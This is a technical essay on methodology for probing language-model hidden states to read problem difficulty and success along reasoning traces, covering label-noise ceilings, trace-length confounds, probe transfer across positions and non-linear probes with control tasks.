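If breaks are evenly spaced, the second term has a variance of 1. If trace lengths typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the first term has a variance of about 0.5. A probe that could read only $u$ would then reach an R² of about $1/1.5 = 0.67$. Signs of progress, such as a boxed answer, could account for most of the probe's score.

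Progress can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that tracked only progress would give similar average estimates for GSM8K and olympiad problems. For Qwen3-4B, the average estimates on the 0-to-1 scale were 0.49 for GSM8K and 0.80 for olympiad problems, very close to the true averages of 0.51 and 0.81. It is also unclear how much of the reported R² comes from late positions, because the main method in *DyCon* uses every break, while the appendix that reports these R² values describes only the state at the first break.

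Tu and colleagues also had models work through MATH's hardest problems and rate the current difficulty from 1 to 3 after each step. The average rating fluctuated but fell overall as the reasoning continued.

If probe scores fall for original difficulty but stay steady for remaining difficulty, that would suggest the hidden states encode how much work is left. A study that used only the original-difficulty label would report that difficulty was lost. Those states would indeed have lost information about original difficulty, but this would not be evidence that the model had lost track of the problem.

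Remaining length is an imperfect label because a model can be nearly finished and wrong. A more direct label is the success rate from the current point onward. A researcher could cut each trace at several places, sample continuations and count the correct answers. With 500 problems, ten positions per trace and 50 continuations per position, this requires 250,000 continuations. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an estimate that takes less compute, using a function that predicts the expected quality of the output from any hidden state. But this function also reads hidden states, so using it as the label for another probe would be partly circular.

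### The ceiling from label noise

Labels from repeated runs contain luck, and the amount is possible to calculate. Let $p$ be a problem's true success rate and $x = k/K$ the estimate from $K$ independent runs. The variance of the estimates across problems has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}$$

The first part is real variation between problems. The second is luck, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. Wang (2025) uses the same decomposition for benchmark scores in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and points out that averaging more runs does not reduce the noise from having a limited sample of problems, so a study needs enough runs and enough problems.

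Suppose the true success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of shapes between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $m = a/(a+b)$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \frac{(a+b)\,m(1-m)}{a+b+1}$$

The luck is therefore $(a+b)/K$ times as large as the real variation. The share of the label's variance that is real, called its reliability, is

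$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{1}{1+(a+b)/K} = \frac{K}{K+a+b}$$

*Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (Nieser and Harris, 2024) describes this measure for hospitals, with patients in place of runs. It shows that reliability is also the squared correlation between true and observed values.

Now take a probe that reads the end of the prompt. Its estimate $\hat{y}$ can't anticipate the luck in later runs, so its covariance with $x$ equals its covariance with $p$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

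$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, x) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, p)\,\sqrt{R}$$

Even a perfect probe therefore has a Pearson correlation of only $\sqrt{R}$ with the label. (Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, not their ranks.) Brain-imaging researchers call this limit a noise ceiling, and *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives the same square root. With $a+b=5$, the ceilings are:

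| Runs per problem | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Noise-free correlation if a probe scores 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

A score of 0.40 is almost perfect with one run per problem and mediocre with 50.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 runs per problem for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which costs more to run. The success-rate probe scored 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting and 0.64 for the Qwen models. If $a+b$ were 5 for every model, correcting for noise would raise these scores to about 0.82 and 0.67, reversing their order. This correction is only approximate because the scores are Spearman correlations, and the true values of $a+b$ probably differ between models. Still, the scores can't be compared reliably without an estimate of each model's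 ceiling.

If a study uses the same label at every position, noise in the label lowers all the scores by the same factor, but it can still make a weak signal look absent. Suppose the noise-free correlation falls from 0.80 at the prompt to 0.25 late in the trace. With five runs per problem, the expected scores are 0.57 and 0.18. On 100 test problems, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study would usually miss the late signal. With 50 runs per problem, the expected late score rises to 0.24, and the study would detect the signal more often.

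Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give a good way to estimate $a$ and $b$. They choose the values that make the observed success counts most probable, where the probability of $k$ successes in $K$ runs is

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{K}{k}\frac{B(k+a,\;K-k+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

and $B$ is the beta function. It would be a mistake to fit a Beta distribution to the observed rates $k/K$ as if they were the true ones, because the luck would then count as real variation. With five runs and a true $a+b$ of 5, matching the variance in this way would give $a+b=2$ and a ceiling of 0.85 instead of 0.71.

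The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also uses a Beta distribution and shows that it implies a power law in how success improves with repeated attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that such power laws appear in several domains but may not hold for every dataset. But the reliability formula works for any distribution if $m(1-m)/\mathrm{Var}(p) - 1$ replaces $a+b$.

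The ceiling requires the luck in the label to be independent of the hidden states. This assumption can fail if a probe reads a late state from one of the $K$ runs used for the label, because that state may already contain a wrong answer. The probe would then predict part of the luck, and its score could rise along the trace even if information about difficulty was fading. Using separate runs for the labels and the hidden states avoids this.

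AUROC also has a ceiling when the label is the outcome of a single run. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with $a=4$ and $b=1$, the model solves 80% of problems on average. Ranking the problems by their true success rates would then give an AUROC of $7/9$, or about 0.78, so an AUROC of 0.75 would be close to the ceiling.

### Too few failures, and labels that change

A model that solves nearly every problem leaves few failures to predict. At 92% accuracy, a test set of 100 problems contains about eight failures, so an AUROC of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

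Small contest sets are worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues average their AUROC scores for GPT-OSS-20B over three test sets, one of which is the 30-problem AIME 2025. At the high setting the model solved 28 of those, so a third of the average depends on where the probe ranks the two unsolved problems.

More runs help only if the true success rates differ between problems. If a model had a 97% chance of solving every problem, about 14% of problems would still have at least one failure in five runs, but which problems those were would be random.

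The changed labels may not be the only reason GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC drops at higher reasoning effort, because the effort instruction in the prompt also alters the hidden states. Using human difficulty as the label keeps the labels fixed, and the linear probes then showed almost no decline, scoring 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83 at low, medium and high effort. Another test is to train a probe on the low-effort states to predict the high-effort outcomes. If it does as badly as the probe on the high-effort states, the high-effort outcomes are probably harder to predict from either set of states.

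### How much the question text gives away

The wording of a problem partly predicts every label. The table compares text baselines with linear probes on the prompt's hidden states. All scores are Spearman correlations on held-out problems, and the two AMC rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Label | Simple text features | Words of the problem (TF-IDF) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, AMC (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.15 (word count) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
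| Success rate, AMC (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.27 (word count) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning length, olympiad-level (Ishraq and colleagues) | 0.52 (twelve features) | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Some difficulty labels are much easier to predict from the words alone than others. A late probe score of 0.6 would be impressive for success rate, but for human difficulty it would be worse than the score of a predictor that uses only the words.

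Ishraq and colleagues built their probe for the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition to predict whether a model's correct answers survive changes to the problem. Their reference model reasoned longer on problems with phrases like "irreducible fraction" or "least", and less on those with "compute" or "what is". On the competition's 34 labeled cases for small models, a word-based predictor of reasoning length did almost as well as the hidden-state probe, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.88. The two methods differed clearly only on the 497 olympiad-level problems, so a small test set can easily hide the difference between them.

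They also tested how concentrated the signal is, by restricting the probe to the directions along which the hidden states vary most. With only the top direction in each layer, the correlation was 0.45. It rose to 0.63 with five directions, 0.75 with 20 and 0.76 with 50. This doesn't mean there are 50 separate kinds of difficulty, only that a good readout draws on many directions, some of which could weaken during reasoning while others stay intact. (Pushing the states along the probe's own direction did not change how long the model reasoned.)

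*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* adds two controls that carry over well to difficulty. One extends Di Cicco's correction for prompt length to the problem's formal features. The other shuffles the difficulty labels and retrains, which shows what score the same procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the problems. Late in a trace, the word-based baseline should also include the text generated so far, because a phrase such as "this is harder than it looks" reveals difficulty to any reader.

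## Measuring how the readout changes along a reasoning trace

A position curve plots a probe's score on held-out problems against the position where the probe reads the hidden state. To draw one, a researcher saves the states at chosen positions for every problem, then fits and tests a separate probe at each position. The difficulty labels and the train-test split stay the same throughout. Even then, the curve can fall for reasons unrelated to the information in the states.

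### Choosing positions and problems

Positions can be set by token count, such as the 500th and 5,000th tokens, or by fraction of the trace, such as 10% and 50%. Each choice gives the probe a different shortcut.

Traces compared at the same token count are at different stages of reasoning. By token 500, the model may be writing up its answer to an easy problem but have barely started on a hard one, so a probe can pick out easy problems by detecting a final answer. Comparing traces at the same fraction of their length roughly matches the stages but not the token counts. The halfway point is token 500 in a 1,000-token trace and token 6,000 in a 12,000-token trace. If the hidden state reflects how much text comes before it, the probe can infer the length of the trace, and longer traces usually belong to harder problems.

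Hidden states reflect progress through a solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve arithmetic problems in numbered steps, and saved the state just before each step began. A linear probe distinguished the states before step 1 from all the others with over 99% accuracy at every layer. Probes trained on these states were also 83% to 93% accurate on solutions written without a prescribed format, so they were detecting more than the step labels. If a late difficulty probe works when position is measured in tokens but not as a fraction of the trace, or the other way round, it is probably relying on stage or length.

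Reading the hidden state at the same kind of token each time also helps, because the state at a digit differs from the state at a comma for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Sun and colleagues read at step markers, and Tu and colleagues at paragraph breaks.

Token counts have a further problem, which is that short traces end before the later positions. The problems that remain are mostly hard, so there is less variation in difficulty left to predict. Suppose a probe's estimates have a correlation of $r$ with difficulty, and the remaining problems have a standard deviation in difficulty that is $u$ times the original. If the estimates are as scattered as before, the correlation among the remaining problems is

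$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If difficulty is normally distributed and only the hardest 38% of problems remain, $u$ is about 0.55. A correlation of 0.80 then falls to 0.59, although nothing in the states has changed.

The remedy is to keep only the problems whose traces reach the last position and recompute every earlier score on that set, including the score at the end of the prompt. This narrows the range of difficulty equally at all positions and keeps the number of training problems constant, so the late probes aren't at a disadvantage.

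### Refitting a probe and transferring it

A refitted probe learns its weights at the position where it is tested, while a transferred probe keeps the weights it learned at another position. Testing every probe at every position gives a square table of scores, with the refitted probes on the diagonal. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call it temporal generalization.

If a probe retrained at a late position succeeds where the probe trained on the prompt fails, difficulty is still linearly encoded there. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for a different property. Linear probes read the end of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B and predicted which of five labels, such as "insult" and "threat", applied to an online comment. With the original instructions, the probes had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. With instructions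 or learned prompts optimized for the task, the same probes scored 0.16 to 0.73. Retraining them raised the scores to 0.74 to 0.80.

Padding the prompt to the same length with unoptimized tokens also made the transferred probes worse. A prompt probe could therefore fail after 5,000 tokens of reasoning just because the state it reads comes 5,000 tokens later. A researcher could measure this effect by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of equal length.

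*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which probes trained on short contexts do badly on very long ones. Training on long contexts lowered the error rate to 2.38%. A better probe design trained only on short contexts reached 2.53%, so the states contained information that the original probes had failed to pick up.

The meaning of a direction can also reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones, then tested it after conversations in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. When the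 conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, the probe's scores flipped with each change of speaker.

A reversal of this kind for difficulty could give a transferred probe a correlation of, say, -0.8. That would be a bad score but strong evidence that the information is present. Averaging correlations over several positions could hide the reversal, because positive and negative values would cancel.

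The Gemma results may also mean that the direction kept its meaning while the model's assessment changed, since the model's own answers changed along with the probe's ratings. It answered 86% of the related questions correctly before the conversation about consciousness and only 36% afterwards. The same could happen with difficulty if the model finds a trick that makes a hard problem easy. The prompt's probe would then underestimate the original difficulty because it was correctly tracking the difficulty of the remaining work.

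Failed transfer has another possible cause. According to *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, it indicates a different format only if the noise is stable. The formula for the transferred probe's correlation shows why. Let $w_s$ be the weights learned at position $s$, $c_t$ the covariance of each entry of the state at position $t$ with difficulty, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance matrix of the entries themselves. Then

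$$\mathrm{corr}(w_s^\top h_t,\, y) = \frac{w_s^\top c_t}{\sigma_y\sqrt{w_s^\top \Sigma_t\, w_s}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of difficulty. The score can drop because $c_t$ has changed, which means that difficulty has moved, or because $\Sigma_t$ has changed, which means that other variation has moved into the probe's way.

Suppose the early state is $(y + r,\; r)$ and the late state is $(y + r,\; -r)$, where $y$ is the difficulty, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and $r$ is independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best early probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $y$ exactly. Applied to the late state, it gives $y + 2r$, which has a correlation of only 0.45 with difficulty. A probe refitted to the late state adds the entries and recovers $y$ exactly. The best probe changes because the noise in the second entry flips sign, even though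 difficulty stays in the first entry.

Comparing average states helps to separate the two causes. In this example, the average hard state minus the average easy state is $(2, 0)$ at both positions, even though the best weights differ. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, compared both kinds of direction in a 3-million-parameter model that they had trained on an arithmetic puzzle. Their property was whether the model's final answer would be correct. They scaled the direction at each of $K$ positions to length 1, called it $u_p$, and measured how stable it was by

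$$S = \frac{K\,\big\lVert \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_p u_p \big\rVert^2 - 1}{K-1}$$

This equals the average cosine similarity between directions at different positions, so it is 1 if the direction never changes and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. The differences between averages were more stable than the probes' weights in every type of model component.

Cosines between probes also need a baseline. With thousands of weights and a few hundred problems, two probes trained at the same position on different halves of the data can point in quite different directions. A cosine between probes from different positions suggests that the readout has changed only if it is well below the cosine between two such same-position probes.

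A transferred probe may occasionally predict difficulty better than the refitted one. This can happen if the late states are too noisy to fit good weights from the available problems, while the transferred probe was trained on cleaner prompt states that gave it usable weights. The refitted probe would then have failed because of its training, and difficulty would still be linearly readable from the late states.

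### When easy problems finish first

One published position curve, from David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, shows how much it can matter when problems drop out. David had Qwen3-8B reason once about each of 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, then trained probes on the final layer to predict whether the answer would be correct. There was a probe for each of ten positions between the 4th and the 512th reasoning token. At each position, David pooled the states of the last four tokens, reduced the result to at most 128 dimensions and fitted a logistic regression.

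The AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 until past token 100, and then declined. By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 traces were left, which is the 38% in the earlier example. David concluded that the decline came from easy problems finishing first. When David scored easy and hard problems separately, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant along the trace, which supports this explanation. AUROC even rose between token 4 and token 32, from 0.77 to 0.84 for easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 for hard ones.

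However, David also stopped generation after 512 new tokens. Qwen3-8B was in its reasoning mode, in which models often write thousands of tokens on competition problems. A trace cut off at token 512 has no final answer, so it can count as correct only if the grader accepts an answer from inside the reasoning. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, which leaves about 621 failures. If all 566 traces that reached the limit were failures, they make up 91% of the failures, and the correctness label mostly reflects whether the model finished within 512 tokens.

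A probe could then score well by predicting length, which Ishraq and colleagues found to be quite predictable from the prompt. Predicting length would get easier as the limit approached, because a state at token 100 may show that the model is about to finish. This could explain why the score held up for so long. David's baseline of prefix length and next-token uncertainty reached only 0.59, but every trace remaining at a given position has the same prefix length, so the baseline doesn't test whether total length explains the result.

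Knowing only whether a problem is in the easy or the hard group also predicts success fairly well. The two groups' solve rates imply that 73% of the successes were easy problems and 82% of the failures were hard ones, so guessing success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one gives an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's 0.84 is only a small improvement for a method that has access to the model's internal states.

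### A decline with the same problems

Bulut's results show that dropout can't fully explain the change in the readout. Bulut applied a closely matched probe to public data without the tight length limit. The data contain 256 solutions sampled from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 128 MATH problems, with up to about 32,000 tokens per solution. Bulut obtained the hidden states by running the recorded text through a compressed, 4-bit copy of the model. The probes used 6,480 of the traces. All of these were still going at token 128 and 94% at token 512, so the set of problems hardly changed.

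| Tokens generated | AUROC across all problems (95% interval) | AUROC within problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 (0.74 to 0.92) | 0.496 (0.47 to 0.53) |
| 8 | 0.678 (0.50 to 0.84) | 0.481 (0.46 to 0.50) |
| 16 | 0.586 (0.46 to 0.71) | 0.495 (0.47 to 0.53) |
| 32 | 0.561 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.525 (0.49 to 0.56) |
| 128 | 0.548 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.515 (0.49 to 0.54) |
| 512 | 0.547 (0.43 to 0.66) | 0.497 (0.47 to 0.53) |

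The probe started at almost the same score as David's and was close to chance by token 16. The intervals at tokens 4 and 16 don't overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the later intervals are wide, and the data at token 512 are still consistent with an AUROC of 0.65.

The third column of the table matters because success depends on both the problem and the attempt. Some of the success–failure pairs that AUROC compares come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so

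$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for all its attempts. Every same-problem pair is then a tie, and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, $\lambda$ is zero and the probe's score can't show whether it detects anything about the attempt.

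Bulut computed the second column from eight traces per problem, or 1,024 in total. About 7% of solutions are failures, which implies roughly 70 failures and 950 successes, or about 68,000 success–failure pairs. The eight traces for one problem can form at most $4 \times 4 = 16$ of these pairs, so same-problem pairs make up at most 3% of the total. The second column therefore compares different problems almost entirely, and can be read as a position curve for model difficulty. In the third column, which uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with the most mixed outcomes, the same probe detected nothing about individual attempts.

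Bulut concludes that a linear probe picks up a "prompt echo" that fades during generation. Label noise can't explain the fading, because the labels were the same at every position and ranking each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.981. Bulut also fitted a new probe at each position, so a shift in the probed direction during the trace wouldn't explain the fading either.

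The hidden states could still encode difficulty in a form that is harder to read. Reasoning models often open with a stock phrase, so after four tokens the traces may be much the same, and most of the differences between states come from the prompt. A dozen tokens later the traces have diverged, and this new variation can obscure the difficulty signal even if the signal is no weaker. Reducing each state to 128 numbers makes this worse, because the method keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they relate to difficulty. Ishraq and colleagues restricted their prompt probe in a similar way and it lost little accuracy, but they tested it before the model had generated any text.

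The data also has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. The 22 problems with mixed outcomes account for 94% of the failures, and the model solved the other 106 more than 99% of the time, so the curve mainly shows whether the probe can separate 22 problems from 106. The training set was even less balanced, with 87% of the traces coming from those 22 problems. At later positions, where every trace is different, a probe trained this way can use much of its capacity to memorize individual attempts. Fitting the same states to human difficulty, with one averaged row per problem, would be a fairer test.

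David and Bulut therefore agree about token 4 but disagree about token 100. They used different models, and Bulut used far fewer problems. The length limit seems to me the most likely reason the gap is so large, because it lets a probe score better by detecting that the model is nearly done. Rerunning David's 1,500 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens would settle this.

Neither curve extends into long reasoning. Since 94% of Bulut's traces continue past the last measured position, the fading happens in their opening lines. The data doesn't reach positions as late as token 5,000. The probes are also linear and use only the last four tokens.

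### Success can become easier to predict

In some studies, probes predict success better later in the trace. Sun and colleagues trained probes on the numbered steps of the instruction-tuned Llama model to predict whether its final answer would be correct. Probes using the change in state from step 1 to step 2 had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers. Those using the last step and the state just before the final answer averaged 0.83, with an AUROC of 0.87 at the best layer. In the puzzle model of Nwadike and colleagues, the AUROC for success reached about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

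This doesn't contradict Bulut's results. Sun and colleagues' solutions typically had about five steps, so their late position is right next to the answer, whereas Bulut's last position is near the start of a long trace. More importantly, a late state can reflect what has happened in the attempt. In the puzzle, the model combines six numbers to reach a target, and one bad move can put the target out of reach until the model backtracks. Each move makes it clearer whether the attempt will succeed, without changing how difficult the puzzle is.

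Hidden states early in an attempt can also carry information about whether that particular attempt will succeed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probes models that apply the same layers repeatedly. After 32 tokens of reasoning, features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did in comparisons between questions, but the hidden states still helped to tell which of two answers to the same question was correct. Bulut also found a weak signal in follow-up tests designed to detect differences between attempts at the same problem. The average AUROC rose to 0.556 at token 32, and three problems stood out with scores of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

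A success probe could therefore score a steady 0.8 along the entire trace even if its score came from difficulty early on and from progress later. A flat success curve isn't evidence that difficulty information has survived, and a falling curve may understate how much of it has been lost. Labels that are the same for every attempt, such as human difficulty, avoid this.

### Removing trace length

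Gjølbye and colleagues used pooled model difficulty, a label of that kind. They chose ten evenly spaced positions in each solution, including the first and last, and fitted a ridge probe at each position in five layers, which gives 50 scores per model. Averaging the states over repeated runs also reduces the variation between attempts.

Because they used fractions of the trace, a probe could have predicted difficulty from trace length. To control for this, they regressed both the difficulty labels and every entry of the hidden states on trace length, then trained the probes on the residuals. These probes gave the R² values of 0.22 to 0.37 on programming problems, with R1-Distill-Llama-8B lowest and Phi-4-Reasoning highest.

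These values can't be compared with an ordinary R², because removing length also removes part of difficulty. If length and difficulty have a correlation of $\rho$, the regression discards a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the labels. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.7, so that 49% of the variance goes, and a probe has an R² of 0.30 on the rest. If the original states also encoded length perfectly, a probe for the original labels would have reached

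$$0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.30 \approx 0.64$$

If they held no information about length, it would have reached only $0.51 \times 0.30 \approx 0.15$. A strong readout and a weak one can have the same corrected score.

Correcting for length can also remove real information about difficulty. A model writes more on a problem partly because the problem is hard, and DyCon's probes showed that hidden states can be used to predict how much reasoning is still to come. If a state encoded difficulty only as expected length, the correction would erase it completely, and the probe's failure would look as if the model had lost the information. Without the correction, though, a probe could succeed just by detecting how many tokens came before. Reporting the scores with and without the correction shows how much they depend on length. A more targeted alternative is to remove only information about the number of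 tokens generated so far, which leaves any information about the expected remaining length in the states.

Each published score is also a peak, the best of 50 combinations of layer and position. The first position is at the start of the solution, where Bulut's probe also worked well. A model with an R² of 0.30 there and zero everywhere else would have the same peak as one with 0.30 throughout. So the peaks show that difficulty was linearly readable somewhere in the solution, beyond what length could predict, but not whether it was still readable near the end.

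Taking the best of 50 scores also inflates the result slightly. Gjølbye and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control that applies to one cell of the grid at a time, but a peak should be compared with the highest score in the whole grid after each shuffle.

One pattern in the peaks suggests that long reasoning may make difficulty harder to read. Gjølbye and colleagues paired each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. On programming problems, the models in each pair had similar scores at the end of the prompt, but the reasoning model always had the lower peak during generation. On logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all be true, the reasoning models peaked between 0.16 and 0.33 and the others between 0.36 and 0.50. Reasoning models write much longer solutions, so the same fraction of the trace is many more tokens from the prompt, which could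 explain their lower peaks. But the correction for length may also have removed more of the difficulty signal from their states, and the peaks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The full grids, with and without the correction, would show whether the gap widens towards the end of the trace.

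## Testing for non-linear information at one position

A linear probe can fail at a late position even if the hidden state there still encodes difficulty, because extracting it may take more than a weighted sum. Training a more flexible probe on the same states can test for this, but its score is harder to interpret. The flexible probe may succeed by predicting difficulty from other information in the state, such as the problem's topic. With only a few hundred training problems, it may also miss difficulty information that is present.

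### Quadratic, kernel and neural-network probes

The smallest step beyond a linear probe is a quadratic one, which also puts weights on products of pairs of entries:

$$\hat{y} = h^\top A h + w^\top h + b$$

This is enough to recover difficulty from the toy state $(a, b)$, where difficulty is the product $ab$. But a state of 3,584 numbers has about 6.4 million distinct products and squares, and a few hundred problems can't determine that many weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) can shrink each state to, say, 50 numbers by keeping the directions along which the states vary most, which leaves 1,275 products and squares. However, PCA may discard the directions that encode difficulty.

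Kernel ridge regression can fit a quadratic function without listing the products. It compares a new state with each training state $h_n$ and adds up the similarities, with a learned coefficient $\beta_n$ for each training problem:

$$\hat{y}(h) = \sum_n \beta_n\, k(h_n, h)$$

The kernel $k(h, h') = (1 + h \cdot h')^2$ gives a quadratic probe with a ridge penalty. With the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert h - h'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, each prediction depends mainly on the training problems with the most similar states. The best coefficients can be calculated directly for either kernel, so stopping training too early can't make the probe fail.

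The most common choice is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$\hat{y} = v^\top g(Wh + c) + b, \qquad g(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Each row of $W$ defines one hidden unit, and 256 units is typical. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, so the result depends on those starting weights, the step size and when training stops.

An MLP can copy any linear probe with two hidden units, since $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$. If an MLP scores clearly below a linear probe on the same states, its training failed to find a better solution that it could represent, so its score is very weak evidence about what the states contain.

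### Othello-GPT

The best-known success of a non-linear probe comes from the Othello model mentioned earlier. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves, then used its hidden states to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, while an MLP probe's error rate fell to 1.7%.

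They also applied both probes to a copy of the network with random weights. The MLP was wrong about 26% of the time there, hardly better than the linear probe's 27% to 29%. So the trained network, not the MLP, had worked out the board from the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels the probe was trained to predict. A linear probe was at most 75.0% accurate when discs were labeled by color, but up to 99.6% accurate when they were labeled by whether they belonged to the player about to move. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe could score roughly 75% by finding every empty square and guessing the color of every disc. The model also used the linear directions, since pushing its states along them changed its predicted moves as effectively as Li and colleagues'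 more complicated edits. The linear edits left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' edits and 2.7 without an edit.

Li and colleagues were right that the states encoded the board, but the MLP's advantage didn't mean the code was non-linear. If an MLP beats a linear probe on difficulty late in a trace, a good follow-up is to look for a variable that reverses the code, as the turn does in Othello. For example, a researcher could fit separate linear probes to states before and after the model's first proposed answer.

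The Othello researchers also had far more data. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games for training their linear probes, whereas most difficulty studies have a few hundred to a few thousand problems.

### Checking that a success comes from the states

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so "love" might always count as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

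On states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was about as accurate on real tags but could memorize many more random ones. With only 10 hidden units, the MLP's accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%. Penalizing large weights and training on fewer sentences also helped in some settings. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not reliably help.

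This control needs adapting for difficulty because problems, unlike words, don't recur in the test set. If every problem gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new problems, so even a huge MLP scores about zero. Random labels can still reveal leaks between the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences in this way for small models trained on formal tasks such as bracket matching. Average control accuracy stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline.

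To detect shortcuts, the random labels should depend on a feature that many problems share. For example, a researcher could assign a random difficulty to each mathematical topic and label every problem with its topic's difficulty. If an MLP predicts these labels well on new problems, it can identify topics, so its score on real difficulty may come from having learned which topics tend to be hard, such as number theory.

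A probe that covers several points in a trace could also use position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with a control that shuffles success labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels had a higher AUROC than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

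Selectivity is harder to compare between positions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes did much worse on random tags when the states came from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the states as well as the probe. If late states made random labels easier to memorize, selectivity could fall along a trace with no change in how well the states encode difficulty. Pimentel and colleagues also object that random tags look nothing like a natural task, since a probe can do no better on an unseen word than guess the most frequent tag. Reporting the real and control scores separately is safer than reporting only their difference.

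A non-linear probe should also be compared with a non-linear baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning traces from two Qwen3 models had reached the right answer. Their probe, a small transformer that reads a hidden state from each step, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A non-linear classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Logistic regression on the same features did worse, so a linear baseline would have made the hidden states look more informative than they are. The probe's lead over the non-linear classifier was below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require before counting a probe as using information in the hidden states.

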